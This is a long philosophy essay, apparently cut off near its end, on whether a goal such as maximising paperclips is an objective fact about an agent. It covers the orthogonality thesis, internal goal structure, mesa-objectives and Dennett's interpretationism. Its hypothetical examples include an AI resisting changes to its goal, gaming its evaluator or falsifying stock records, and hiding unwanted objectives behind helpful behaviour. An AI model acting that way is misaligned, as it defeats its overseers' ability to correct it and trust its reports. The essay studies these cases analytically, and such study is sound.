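# Is a goal such as maximising paperclips an objective fact about an agent?

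## The paperclip maximiser and three senses of "objective"

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical agent that always chooses the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a stock example of a very capable machine with a goal that no human shares. The philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described an early version, a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to manufacture paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal. *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that paperclips were chosen because hardly anyone would build such a machine and because the goal carries no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

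The example usually appears in arguments about the dangers of AI. It also raises an older question about what makes it true that an agent has one goal rather than another.

### A choice between two factories

An agent is a system that selects actions. This definition leaves out goals because whether an agent must have one is part of the dispute.

Suppose an agent can build one of two factories. Factory A will certainly produce 1,000 paperclips. Factory B will produce 3,000 if a new machine works and none if it fails, and the agent thinks either result equally likely. The expected number of paperclips is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. That is 1,000 for factory A and 0.5 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 1,500 for factory B, so a paperclip maximiser builds B. If the machine then fails, the agent was still a paperclip maximiser, because the definition concerns what it expected.

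A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the agent prefers actions with a higher expected number. In general form, the agent picks the action *a* with the largest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. In the factory case U(*o*) is simply the number of paperclips. Doubling every utility would change no choice (A would score 2,000 and B 3,000), so the size of the numbers is partly a convention. Their shape matters, though. If the utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, A would score about 31.6 and B about 27.4, and the agent would build A. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, another entry on the LessWrong wiki, suggests a more detailed function, which multiplies the number of paperclips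 by the time that each one lasts. An agent with that function would pass up 1,500 paperclips that rust away in ten years for 1,000 that last a century. "Maximising paperclips" is therefore a loose name for several utility functions, which sometimes recommend different actions.

An agent pursues a final goal, or terminal goal, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The builder of factory B wants steel only to make paperclips, and would stop buying it if it found a way to make them without steel.

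A policy is a rule that specifies which action a system takes in each situation. Part of this agent's policy might be to build B if the new machine has more than a one-in-three chance of working, and otherwise to build A. This rule does not refer to paperclips, and although a paperclip maximiser would follow it, so would an agent that cared only about money and earned a fixed sum per paperclip. Someone who watches the agent sees part of its policy in action, but the claim that its final goal is paperclips goes beyond a description of that policy.

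### The orthogonality thesis

The paperclip maximiser is best known as an illustration of the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward under that name in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the thesis, intelligence and final goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He shows how narrow this definition is with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't mind pains on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

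The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in passing that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations (the quotation marks are his), those motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, meaning that they affect how it decides. That aside matters more than the thesis for the question of what makes a goal attribution true.

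Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, meaning one for which it is feasible to work out which actions would serve it, there is some possible agent that pursues it. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not a tractable goal, because nobody could do it. In the strong form, pursuing a tractable goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Yudkowsky supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and would remember to grow food and do research along the way. He argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well, and would need no blind spot to stop it noticing how pointless paperclips are.

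Both forms concern the whole range of possible designs. A design that could never pursue paperclips is not a counterexample, because Yudkowsky claims only that "at least one possible agent" does so. Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute the thesis. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, for example, denies that agents divide neatly into a part that holds goals and a part that holds beliefs.

### Three claims in one word

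People who argue about whether goals are "objective" may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that an agent has its goal no matter who describes it. Blood types are objective in this way. They differ from person to person, and a laboratory can record one wrongly without changing the blood. If goals are like blood types, a goal attribution (a statement that a particular system has a particular goal) can be true of one agent and false of another, and an observer can be mistaken about either.

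They may instead mean that a goal has authority over every reasoner, so that anyone who thinks well enough has reason to adopt it, just as they have reason to accept a valid inference in logic. (A goal could have this authority even if some possible minds would never accept it; *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* makes that point about mathematics.) Whether anyone has a goal doesn't settle whether anyone ought to pursue it, or the reverse. A machine might really pursue paperclips, for example, although no one ought to. Yudkowsky relies on this separation when he says that his thesis implies nothing about moral relativism. A paperclip maximiser computes how many paperclips an action will lead to, not whether paperclips are worth having, so an observer learns nothing about their worth by watching it succeed. The LessWrong commenter Gerardus Mercator makes a similar point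 about the agent itself. It could understand that other standards of better and worse exist, but it would have no reason to apply them, because doing so would lead to a worse outcome by its own standard.

Lastly, a goal can be beyond doubt because someone stipulated it. If a geometry exercise begins "let ABC be a right-angled triangle", a student who measures the right angle in the printed figure and gets 88 degrees has not refuted the exercise. "Imagine an agent whose only final goal is paperclips" works in the same way. No evidence inside the thought experiment could count against the goal, because whoever wrote the example stipulated it. This certainty can be mistaken for a sign that the goal is an especially hard fact about the agent.

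### An argument at cross purposes

People easily confuse these claims, as a discussion on LessWrong shows. A poster objected that the orthogonality thesis assumes that objective norms or values do not exist. The poster argued that nobody has shown this, that such values might exist undiscovered, and that an advanced AI would not make the mistake of ruling them out. Someone replied that the thesis is instead about whether a specific agent could have a specific goal, and that the agent could ignore objective values even if they exist.

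The poster was talking about authority, and the reply was talking about possession. The reply is right about the thesis as Bostrom states it. He allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that these facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them. The thesis could still be true in that case, because an agent might plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such facts. To challenge the thesis, the poster would also have to claim that skill at planning is enough to discover the true values and that discovering them is enough to change what an agent pursues. Those are substantial claims, and they don't follow from the mere possibility that objective values exist.

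Defenders of the thesis make the same mistake. Another participant, who accepted a weak version, also treated the thesis as depending on whether objective values exist. This participant thought it very unlikely that they do, but the thesis could be true even if they did.

The successful reply also has a gap, because it assumes that there is a fact about which goal an agent has. A thought experiment in a related post, *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, makes this harder to assume. An agent's final goal is to produce cups, but it knows that on New Year's Eve this goal will change to producing paperclips. The only action open to it is to start a paperclip factory, and the question is when it does so. One commenter proposed describing the agent as having a single unchanging goal, which is to produce cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on. The commenter added that how people conceptualise the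 goal has no effect on what the machine does in response to new orders.

That is correct if the order to switch comes as a surprise, since neither version of the agent can then prepare. With advance notice, the two descriptions lead to different predictions. An agent that cares only about cups until midnight has no reason to start the factory early or to hold back. An agent with the single dated goal starts it early enough to have paperclips when the date arrives. Behaviour could therefore show which description fits only if the agent has notice. Much of the disagreement about goals is over whether there is still a fact about which goal the agent had when nothing it did would have distinguished the two.

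The same scenario came up in the comments on *Alignment is not intelligent*, a post that attacks the orthogonality thesis. One commenter looked for the answer in the program. If the code ranks options by the number of cups and breaks ties at random, the commenter argued, the agent will choose its starting time at random, because every starting time yields the same number of cups. The commenter distinguished this program from one that maximises a stored variable called "utility", which would be a different agent with a different goal. The post's author declined to argue about code, replying that the point was philosophical and that an agent that followed such an algorithm would not be intelligent. The commenter located the goal in the mechanism, while the author located it in what a wise agent would accept on reflection. Neither had argued for their choice, and the exchange ended without agreement.

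### From a stipulated agent to a built one

Stipulating a paperclip maximiser does not settle whether any system someone has built is one. We have to examine the system to find out, just as a surveyor has to measure the corner of a field to learn whether it is square.

Suppose engineers train a system on records of past decisions about factories, and it then picks factory B. In all the records, the factory with more expected paperclips also had more expected revenue and used more steel, so the system's choices fit a goal of maximising paperclips, revenue or steel use equally well. If the engineers call it a paperclip maximiser in their documentation, they have recorded the goal they hoped it would have. This problem doesn't arise in a thought experiment, because its inventor stipulates the goal.

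Some cases lie in between. Part of Yudkowsky's argument for the thesis rests on mathematical specifications of agents with vast computing power, in which whoever writes the specification can choose any utility function U. U is a term in the formula that produces every choice the agent makes, so choosing the goal also fixes how the agent works. These specifications are good evidence that the idea of a paperclip maximiser is coherent, but much weaker evidence about systems that come about in other ways, which may contain nothing that corresponds to U.

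Bostrom attached a condition of this kind to his early argument that a superintelligence would keep whatever final goal it began with. The argument applies if the system has "a definite, declarative goal-structure" with a clearly identified top goal. He thought that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, might have no top goal. An AI system could resemble either the formula or a person in this respect.

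The orthogonality thesis does not settle the question either. In a footnote to the later paper, Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among possible minds, from empirical orthogonality, a claim about what happens to arbitrary goals under realistic training, selection and competition. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who argue for the possibility and then assume something stronger will overestimate the chance of hostile AI. But even a forecast of which goals AI systems will end up with presupposes some account of what it is for a system to have a goal.

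Three of the main views supply such an account. Goal realists hold that a goal attribution is true because of how the agent works inside, regardless of who describes it. Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever goals the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. On the as-if view, a goal is a device modellers use to describe a system as if it maximised something. A fourth view concerns authority. It holds that some goals are binding, meaning that every sufficiently rational agent would have reason to adopt them, whatever it wanted before.

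## The view that a goal is part of how an agent works

Goal realism is most plausible for a machine whose designer can point to the part that contains the goal. Suppose an agent has three parts. Its world model predicts the outcome of a given plan. Its evaluator scores each predicted outcome by the number of paperclips in it. Its search generates plans, runs each one through the world model and the evaluator, and carries out the plan with the highest score.

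The agent owns a roll of wire, and its search generates four plans.

| Plan | Predicted paperclips | Predicted staples |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the wire | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a paperclip machine | 2,000 | 0 |
| Straighten the wire, then buy a paperclip machine | 3,000 | 0 |
| Buy a staple machine | 0 | 5,000 |

The agent straightens the wire and buys the paperclip machine. Suppose an engineer changes only the evaluator, so that it counts staples instead of paperclips. The world model makes the same predictions and the search generates the same plans, but the agent buys the staple machine. It also phones different suppliers, and if the machine is out of stock it looks for a second-hand one. The engineer didn't program this behaviour, which follows from the new evaluator together with what the agent already knew about suppliers and machines.

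Changes to the other parts have different effects. If the search can only generate plans with a single step, the agent never considers straightening the wire, so it still aims for paperclips but makes 2,000 instead of 3,000. If the world model mixes up the two columns of the table, the agent buys the staple machine, as it did with the new evaluator, but this time it expects 5,000 paperclips and gets none. If it can learn from experience, it will correct its predictions and go back to making paperclips, whereas the agent that counts staples has no mistake to correct.

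### The evaluator-replacement test

These comparisons suggest that a component carries the goal if changing it changes what the agent steers towards but not how competent the agent is. Competence here means how accurately the agent predicts outcomes and how close its chosen plan comes to the best available, as judged by its current evaluator. The evaluator passes this test because the agent picks the best of its four plans both before and after the engineer replaces the evaluator. The search fails because limiting it made the agent less competent without redirecting it. The world model fails because changing it redirected the agent only by making its predictions worse.

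The same approach separates final goals from instrumental ones. The agent may stop buying wire if its predictions change, but it will keep ranking outcomes by number of paperclips unless its evaluator changes.

The agent's goal is to make paperclips, not to get a high score by making them. We can see this by adding a fifth plan, in which the agent rewrites its evaluator to return a million whatever happens. The world model predicts that this plan leads to no paperclips, so the current evaluator scores it at 0 and the search rejects it. A different machine, whose search ranks plans by the score the evaluator will display afterwards, would choose it. People could describe either machine as "maximising its score", but the two have different goals because their parts are connected differently.

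Psychologists use a related test on animals. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenters then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea, and put the animals back at the lever with no reward on offer. Animals that had not trained for too long pressed less. They could not have learned this at the lever, which now delivered nothing, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with the reward's new value. An animal that pressed out of habit would have carried on. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* also describes a second procedure, which leaves the value of the reward alone and changes what the action brings about. The experimenters hand out the reward whether or not the animal presses, and the animal again presses less. The drug corresponds to a change in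 the paperclip agent's evaluator, and the free rewards correspond to a change in its world model.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this ability to combine with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They also give a reason to think that a goal is more than the behaviour it produces. Suppose a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and takes the best route to both. On another occasion it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and takes a different route. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals and then plans, it finds a route that collects all three. Goals can therefore combine sensibly even when the behaviours they produce can't. This makes sense if the rat plans from a goal, but is puzzling if "goal" is only a name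 for the route.

The replacement test can fail to detect a goal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if a procedure fails to make the outcome less valuable to the subject, a goal-directed action will look like a habit. An engineer who edits the wrong part of an evaluator could make the same mistake. Lack of skill can also hide a goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers an agent that learns to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge and receives a reward only for the opening state. If its trainers move the reward to the end of the game, the agent will learn to finish the game only if it explores enough. Because the reward changes during training, the example doesn't show whether the trained agent contains an evaluator. But a running agent may also lack the skill to pursue a new goal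 after its evaluator is edited.

### Optimisers and bottle caps

The best-known definition of this kind in AI safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it physically runs, and we can't determine this from its behaviour alone. In the paper's terms, a bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle but has no goal, because its designer searched for a way to do this and the cap itself doesn't search.

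Hubinger and colleagues accept that an observer can always infer some objective from a system's behaviour. Even a brick "optimises" an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the brick does and 0 to everything else. They call an objective inferred this way the behavioural objective, and the one that a trained system's search actually uses the mesa-objective.

A network might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its search could score plans by whether they end at a door, or by whether they end at something red. Networks of both kinds would behave identically in training, but in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, one would head for a door and the other for a red object. A goal realist will say that the two networks had different goals all along, since each was already using its own objective in training. The designers rewarded both for the same thing,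 so the reward can't be what made their goals different. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a practical version of this problem, in which a system with unwanted objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives. This is one reason researchers look for goals inside networks.

The replacement test is more permissive than this definition. A thermostat turned from 20 degrees to 25 will steer towards 25 as well as it steered towards 20. The setting therefore passes the test, although the thermostat doesn't search through plans. Goal realists can either accept that the thermostat has a very simple goal or add search as a requirement. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

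Internal structure also limits which goals an agent can have. Abel and Ho describe a theorem about reward functions that depend only on the agent's latest experience. In any finite environment of the standard kind, some division of policies into good and bad cannot be expressed by any such function. For example, an agent might pass through two rooms and turn left or right in each, where the good policies are those that turn the same way twice. If *L₁* is the reward for turning left in the first room, and so on, the two good policies earn *L₁* + *L₂* and *R₁* + *R₂*, while the bad ones earn *L₁* + *R₂* and *R₁* + *L₂*. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the good policies cannot both score higher than both bad ones. An evaluator that remembered the first turn could rank them correctly, so whether an agent can have the goal of turning the same way twice depends on what its evaluator can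 remember.

### An agent that never gets its paperclips

A simpler proposal ignores the agent's parts and holds that an agent has the goal of making paperclips if it would act to get more paperclips whenever it had the chance. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) traces this idea to theories that became popular from the 1940s, when heat-seeking missiles and other self-correcting machines made philosophers wonder what such devices share with animals. These theories define goal-directedness by two features of behaviour. A system is plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances on the way. A falcon hunting in a field is both. On these theories, what a system is directed at doesn't depend on its designer's intentions, so a weapon could be directed at innocent people even if its designer meant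 it for someone else.

The difficulty is that many goals are never reached. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. Its behaviour fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. The obvious fix is to say that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that this fix runs into the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain circumstances.

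Suppose a guard program watches the paperclip agent's search. As soon as the search settles on a plan for making paperclips, the guard replaces the agent's evaluator with one that counts staples. The agent would make no paperclips even if someone gave it wire and a machine, yet until the guard acts, it ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink, after C. B. Martin's example of a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire. Before anything touches it, the wire is live, even though no current would flow through a conductor that touched it.

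David Lewis tried to rule out finks by requiring that the inner property responsible for the disposition stay in place for long enough. The claim about the agent then becomes that it would make paperclips if it had wire and a machine and kept its evaluator. The guard is no longer a counterexample. But suppose the guard leaves the agent alone and instead cuts the power to the paperclip machine every time it starts. The agent keeps its evaluator and still makes no paperclips. This kind of interference is called an antidote, and it blocks the result without changing the thing that has the disposition. For example, boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium by absorbing its radiation.

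The claim can also be true of an agent that lacks the goal, in cases called mimickers. An agent whose evaluator measures its owner's approval will make paperclips at every opportunity if the owner always wants them, even though paperclips are not its final goal.

Defenders of the simple proposal could add "unless something gets in the way". Tugby replies that a list of everything that might get in the way would never end. If an obstacle is whatever stops the agent making paperclips, the claim becomes that the agent would make paperclips unless something stopped it, which is true of anything. Changing "make paperclips" to "try to make paperclips" doesn't help either. The agent with no power would still try, perhaps by looking for a generator, but trying already means acting with a goal, so the definition would be circular.

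Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition can work. He suggests reversing the explanation, so that the agent would make more paperclips in various circumstances because it has that goal. On this view, goal-directedness might be a power, a real property directed at a result even if the result never happens. In the same way, salt is soluble even if it never dissolves.

For the paperclip agent, goal realists can say more specifically that, given the agent's predictions, its search returns the plan with the most predicted paperclips. This claim doesn't use a word like "try", and cutting the power to the paperclip machine doesn't make it false. In the example with the guard, the claim is true until the guard replaces the evaluator and false afterwards, as it should be, because the guard has changed the agent's goal.

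This view also covers goals that nobody could achieve, which Tugby concedes may be a problem for his own account. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering at random serves the goal of finding cheese as well as anything else does, so nobody could tell from the mouse's movements whether it had that goal. On this view, the mouse still has the goal if it plans with an evaluator that scores cheese. But the view works only for systems with suitable parts, and Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations of their goals.

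### Motivations without an explicit goal

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out in 2025, requires less structure. It treats an AI's decisions as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its behaviour. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. A paperclip motivation would favour actions predicted to produce paperclips, while other motivations in the same AI might favour something else. A motivation can be as modest as a tendency to close every bracket in code, so an AI can have motivations without having a single final goal.

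The model doesn't need an explicit representation of a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to predict what the AI will do, without claiming that the AI contains a mechanism shaped like a motivation or a belief. Goal realists can accept the part about cognitive patterns, because whether a computation influences an action is a fact about the AI. But the goal assigned to a given pattern depends on which description best predicts the AI's choices, which is closer to interpretationism.

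### A variable named "paperclips"

The example so far assumes that the evaluator counts paperclips. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for making this sort of assumption about their own programs. In a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he argued that a researcher who names a piece of code "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott said the researcher should name it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell thinks the habit persists. One of her examples is a remark by the head of the AI company DeepMind that the "goal" of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players.

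McDermott was right that we can't tell what an agent's goal is from the name of a variable. Renaming the variable in the paperclip agent would not change how the agent behaves. We learn little more from the reward numbers, because a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, as Abel and Ho point out.

The agent's goal depends on how the variable is connected to everything else. Suppose the designers called the variable "paperclips" but set it to the predicted total in the factory's stock database. If making false entries is easier than making paperclips, the agent will make false entries. The designers would then be wrong about its goal, and they could find this out by tracing where the number comes from. McDermott's warning therefore fits goal realism well, because the name can only be wrong if there is a fact about what the goal is.

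Tracing the connections inside an agent may not be enough to identify its goal, however. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that the environment partly defines a goal. Goal realists can accept this, because a fact can depend on the environment without depending on anyone's opinion. For example, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, whatever a doctor calls it, and the doctor may be unable to tell the cause from the skin. But goal realists do have to give up the idea that examining the inside of an agent will always reveal its goal.

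### A goal with no single location

A trained network may have no separate evaluator to replace. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by radically different means, and that one system may contain several algorithms for pursuing it. They cite research on mice whose brains track their progress through a task, which they interpret as showing that the mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

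A goal can be a fact about how an agent works even if different agents implement it through different mechanisms. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch work differently, but it is a fact about each that it keeps time. The variety of mechanisms does make it hard to build one detector that finds goals in every system. A goal also doesn't need a single location, just as a file can be on a disk while stored in hundreds of fragments. If the paperclip agent's evaluator were spread over a thousand connections, an engineer could still redirect the agent to staples by changing them all together.

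But the test becomes trivial if the engineer can change as much as they like, because anything will make staples if they rebuild enough of it. Take a robot that follows a fixed list of responses, such as one that fires a laser at whatever looks blue. To make it produce staples, the engineer would have to work out the right response to every situation and write it into the list, so the competence would come from the engineer. A change should therefore count only if it also redirects the system in situations the engineer had not worked out beforehand, as when the paperclip agent went looking for a second-hand staple machine.

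With this limit, the evaluator passes and the list of responses fails. A trained network might fall in between. One change might make it pursue staples instead of paperclips whenever it plans a factory, but have no effect when it orders office supplies. Goal realists should then say that the network has the goal to some degree or only in some settings, and accept that a capable system might have no final goal.

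## The view that a goal is a pattern an interpreter finds in behaviour

Interpretationists can say what a trained network wants from the best interpretation of its behaviour. They don't need to find an evaluator inside it, so their approach still applies if every network works differently inside. But they have to explain what makes one interpretation better than another.

### The intentional stance

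The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that the best interpretation is the one that predicts best. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three methods of prediction. With the physical stance, a physicist predicts what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. With the design stance, people assume that the object works as designed, which is how they can tell, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. With the intentional stance, they treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

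Suppose an observer has watched the agent with the roll of wire for a month but has never seen its code. A supplier tells the agent that paperclip machines are out of stock. Assuming that the agent wants to make paperclips, the observer predicts that it will ring another supplier to ask about the machines. Working out the same prediction from the agent's circuits could take years. According to Dennett, an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and there is nothing more to having them.

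This definition may seem to include too much, but Dennett excludes objects when attributing beliefs and desires to them adds no predictive power. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which someone could describe as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already.

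A thermostat is a harder case because an engineer could use the same mechanism to regulate the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that it wants warmth in particular. Dennett then imagines adding abilities to it, such as an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and a way to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device less suitable for any other job, until in practice only one interpretation fits. In the same way, a counter that stops a press after 1,000 paperclips could just as well count bottle tops, but a machine that recognises paperclips by sight, tests their springiness and negotiates the price of wire would be hard to interpret as pursuing anything other than paperclips.

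In Dennett's account, people first find that the intentional stance works on an object, and only then interpret some of its inner states as representations. A state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour that the stance predicts. Goal realists might give the opposite explanation, that the richer machine has a goal because the additions gave it the right inner parts.

### Patterns that anyone could miss

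If prediction is all that matters, whether something has goals might seem to depend on how clever the predictor is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict everything humans do from the motions of particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to humans, so perhaps from their point of view humans have none.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a fact about the world. They can foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But he or countless other people could have placed the order with different movements and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what all those movements have in common. People can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it would work is an objective matter.

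Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes that a pattern in any data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He prints rectangles of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and then corrupts some of the dots at random. A list of every dot takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer if there are few exceptions.

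The same test applies to goals. Suppose the paperclip agent makes 1,000 decisions with four options each. A full record takes two bits per decision, or 2,000 bits. Suppose also that the reader knows how many paperclips each option would have produced, and that it takes 200 bits to write "it took the option with the most paperclips". Each exception to this rule adds about 12 bits (ten to identify the decision and two to say what the agent did instead). If the agent broke the rule ten times, the whole description would take 320 bits. With 150 exceptions it would take 2,000 bits and save nothing, although a more efficient code would use fewer.

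Dennett calls his position a mild realism. He thinks the pattern exists before anyone notices it, and that people can be wrong about it. He notes that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger view, that beliefs and desires are real only if structures in the brain match them. Dennett thinks such structures may well exist, but that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't prove they do. Selection can produce behaviour that fits a rule without storing the rule anywhere, as birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that no bird represents.

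Dennett has not always sounded like a realist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which he describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although people cannot avoid talking about them. Taken alone, the passage is close to the as-if view. The test in *Real Patterns* gives him a reason to stop short of that view, because a short description that predicts well must be tracking something real.

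### Two interpreters and one woman

The same data can contain several patterns, which is a problem for this view. The philosopher of science McAllister raised this problem for empirical data in general, asking how anyone could tell which of the many patterns are evidence of a real phenomenon.

Dennett accepts that interpreters face the same situation. He imagines that Jones and Brown each have an interpretation of a woman, Ella, and bet on what she will do. They usually agree. When they don't, sometimes Jones wins and sometimes Brown does, and both make money. Neither finds anything in his own mistakes that would help him improve. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if Brown is right, Jones's interpretation may be as good as his. Jones can count this as one of the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was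 wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There need be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires, and an observer may choose between them on practical grounds.

The philosopher Donald Davidson also thought that more than one interpretation could fit a person, and he considered this harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett answers that Jones and Brown sometimes make different bets, which two people using different temperature scales would have no reason to do.

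This view gives up the idea that "its final goal is paperclips" must be either true or false. If Jones says that a factory system wants paperclips and Brown says that it wants revenue, both may have found real patterns. Dennett can still call it an objective fact that both interpretations work and most others don't. But he admits that a close look at what was happening inside Ella just before she acted would have favoured Brown, and he sets this aside because using such details means leaving the intentional stance. Goal realists will object that there is no reason to stay in that stance when better evidence is available.

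The example also relies on both interpreters making mistakes. If the factory system chose paperclips every time they conflicted with revenue, Brown would lose those bets and have no gains elsewhere to offset them. Perfectly regular behaviour can still fit more than one goal, but for a different reason. Disagreements like the one over Ella have more room to arise when the agent is more erratic, and people are probably more erratic than a well-built paperclip maximiser would be.

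### Charity about beliefs and charity about ends

An interpreter who is willing to assign strange enough beliefs can match almost any goal to almost any action. For example, a man who buys a mile of wire may want to make paperclips and believe he needs wire. He may also want to be poor and believe that buying wire is the fastest way to waste money. Either explanation makes his purchase rational.

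Philosophers limit this freedom with a principle of charity. Davidson developed his version for someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can't work out what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and can't discover the beliefs without understanding the sentences. Davidson proposed that the interpreter start by assuming the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and then revise.

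In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. One of Lewis's principles is that the beliefs and desires the interpreter attributes to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, is that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given the life he has led. Under this principle, if someone has deceived Karl for years, the interpreter should attribute false beliefs to him.

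It is easy to be charitable about the paperclip maximiser's beliefs. An interpreter can assume that the maximiser knows what wire is for, because it has read the suppliers' catalogues. But Lewis's principle and Dennett's method also cover desires. Dennett tells the interpreter to attribute the desires a system ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. This list doesn't include paperclips, and Dennett says that bizarre or harmful desires need a special story.

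If an interpreter requires only coherence, an agent can have any goal, as long as its actions and beliefs fit together in pursuit of it. A stricter interpreter would also require the goal to be intelligible, meaning that we can see what the agent finds worthwhile in it. By that standard, a creature might turn everything it can reach into paperclips without wanting paperclips, if we couldn't see what it found worthwhile in them.

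The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic example in *Intention* (1957). A man says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he finds desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or is delightful in some way, or perhaps he wants a thing to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, the listener no longer understands what he means by "want". The answer doesn't have to be a moral one. Anscombe could make sense even of Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good, because Satan might value having a will that has never submitted.

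Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or even noise, or as a means to anything else. Quinn argues that this state gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, because merely being disposed to do something doesn't make it worth doing, even from his own point of view.

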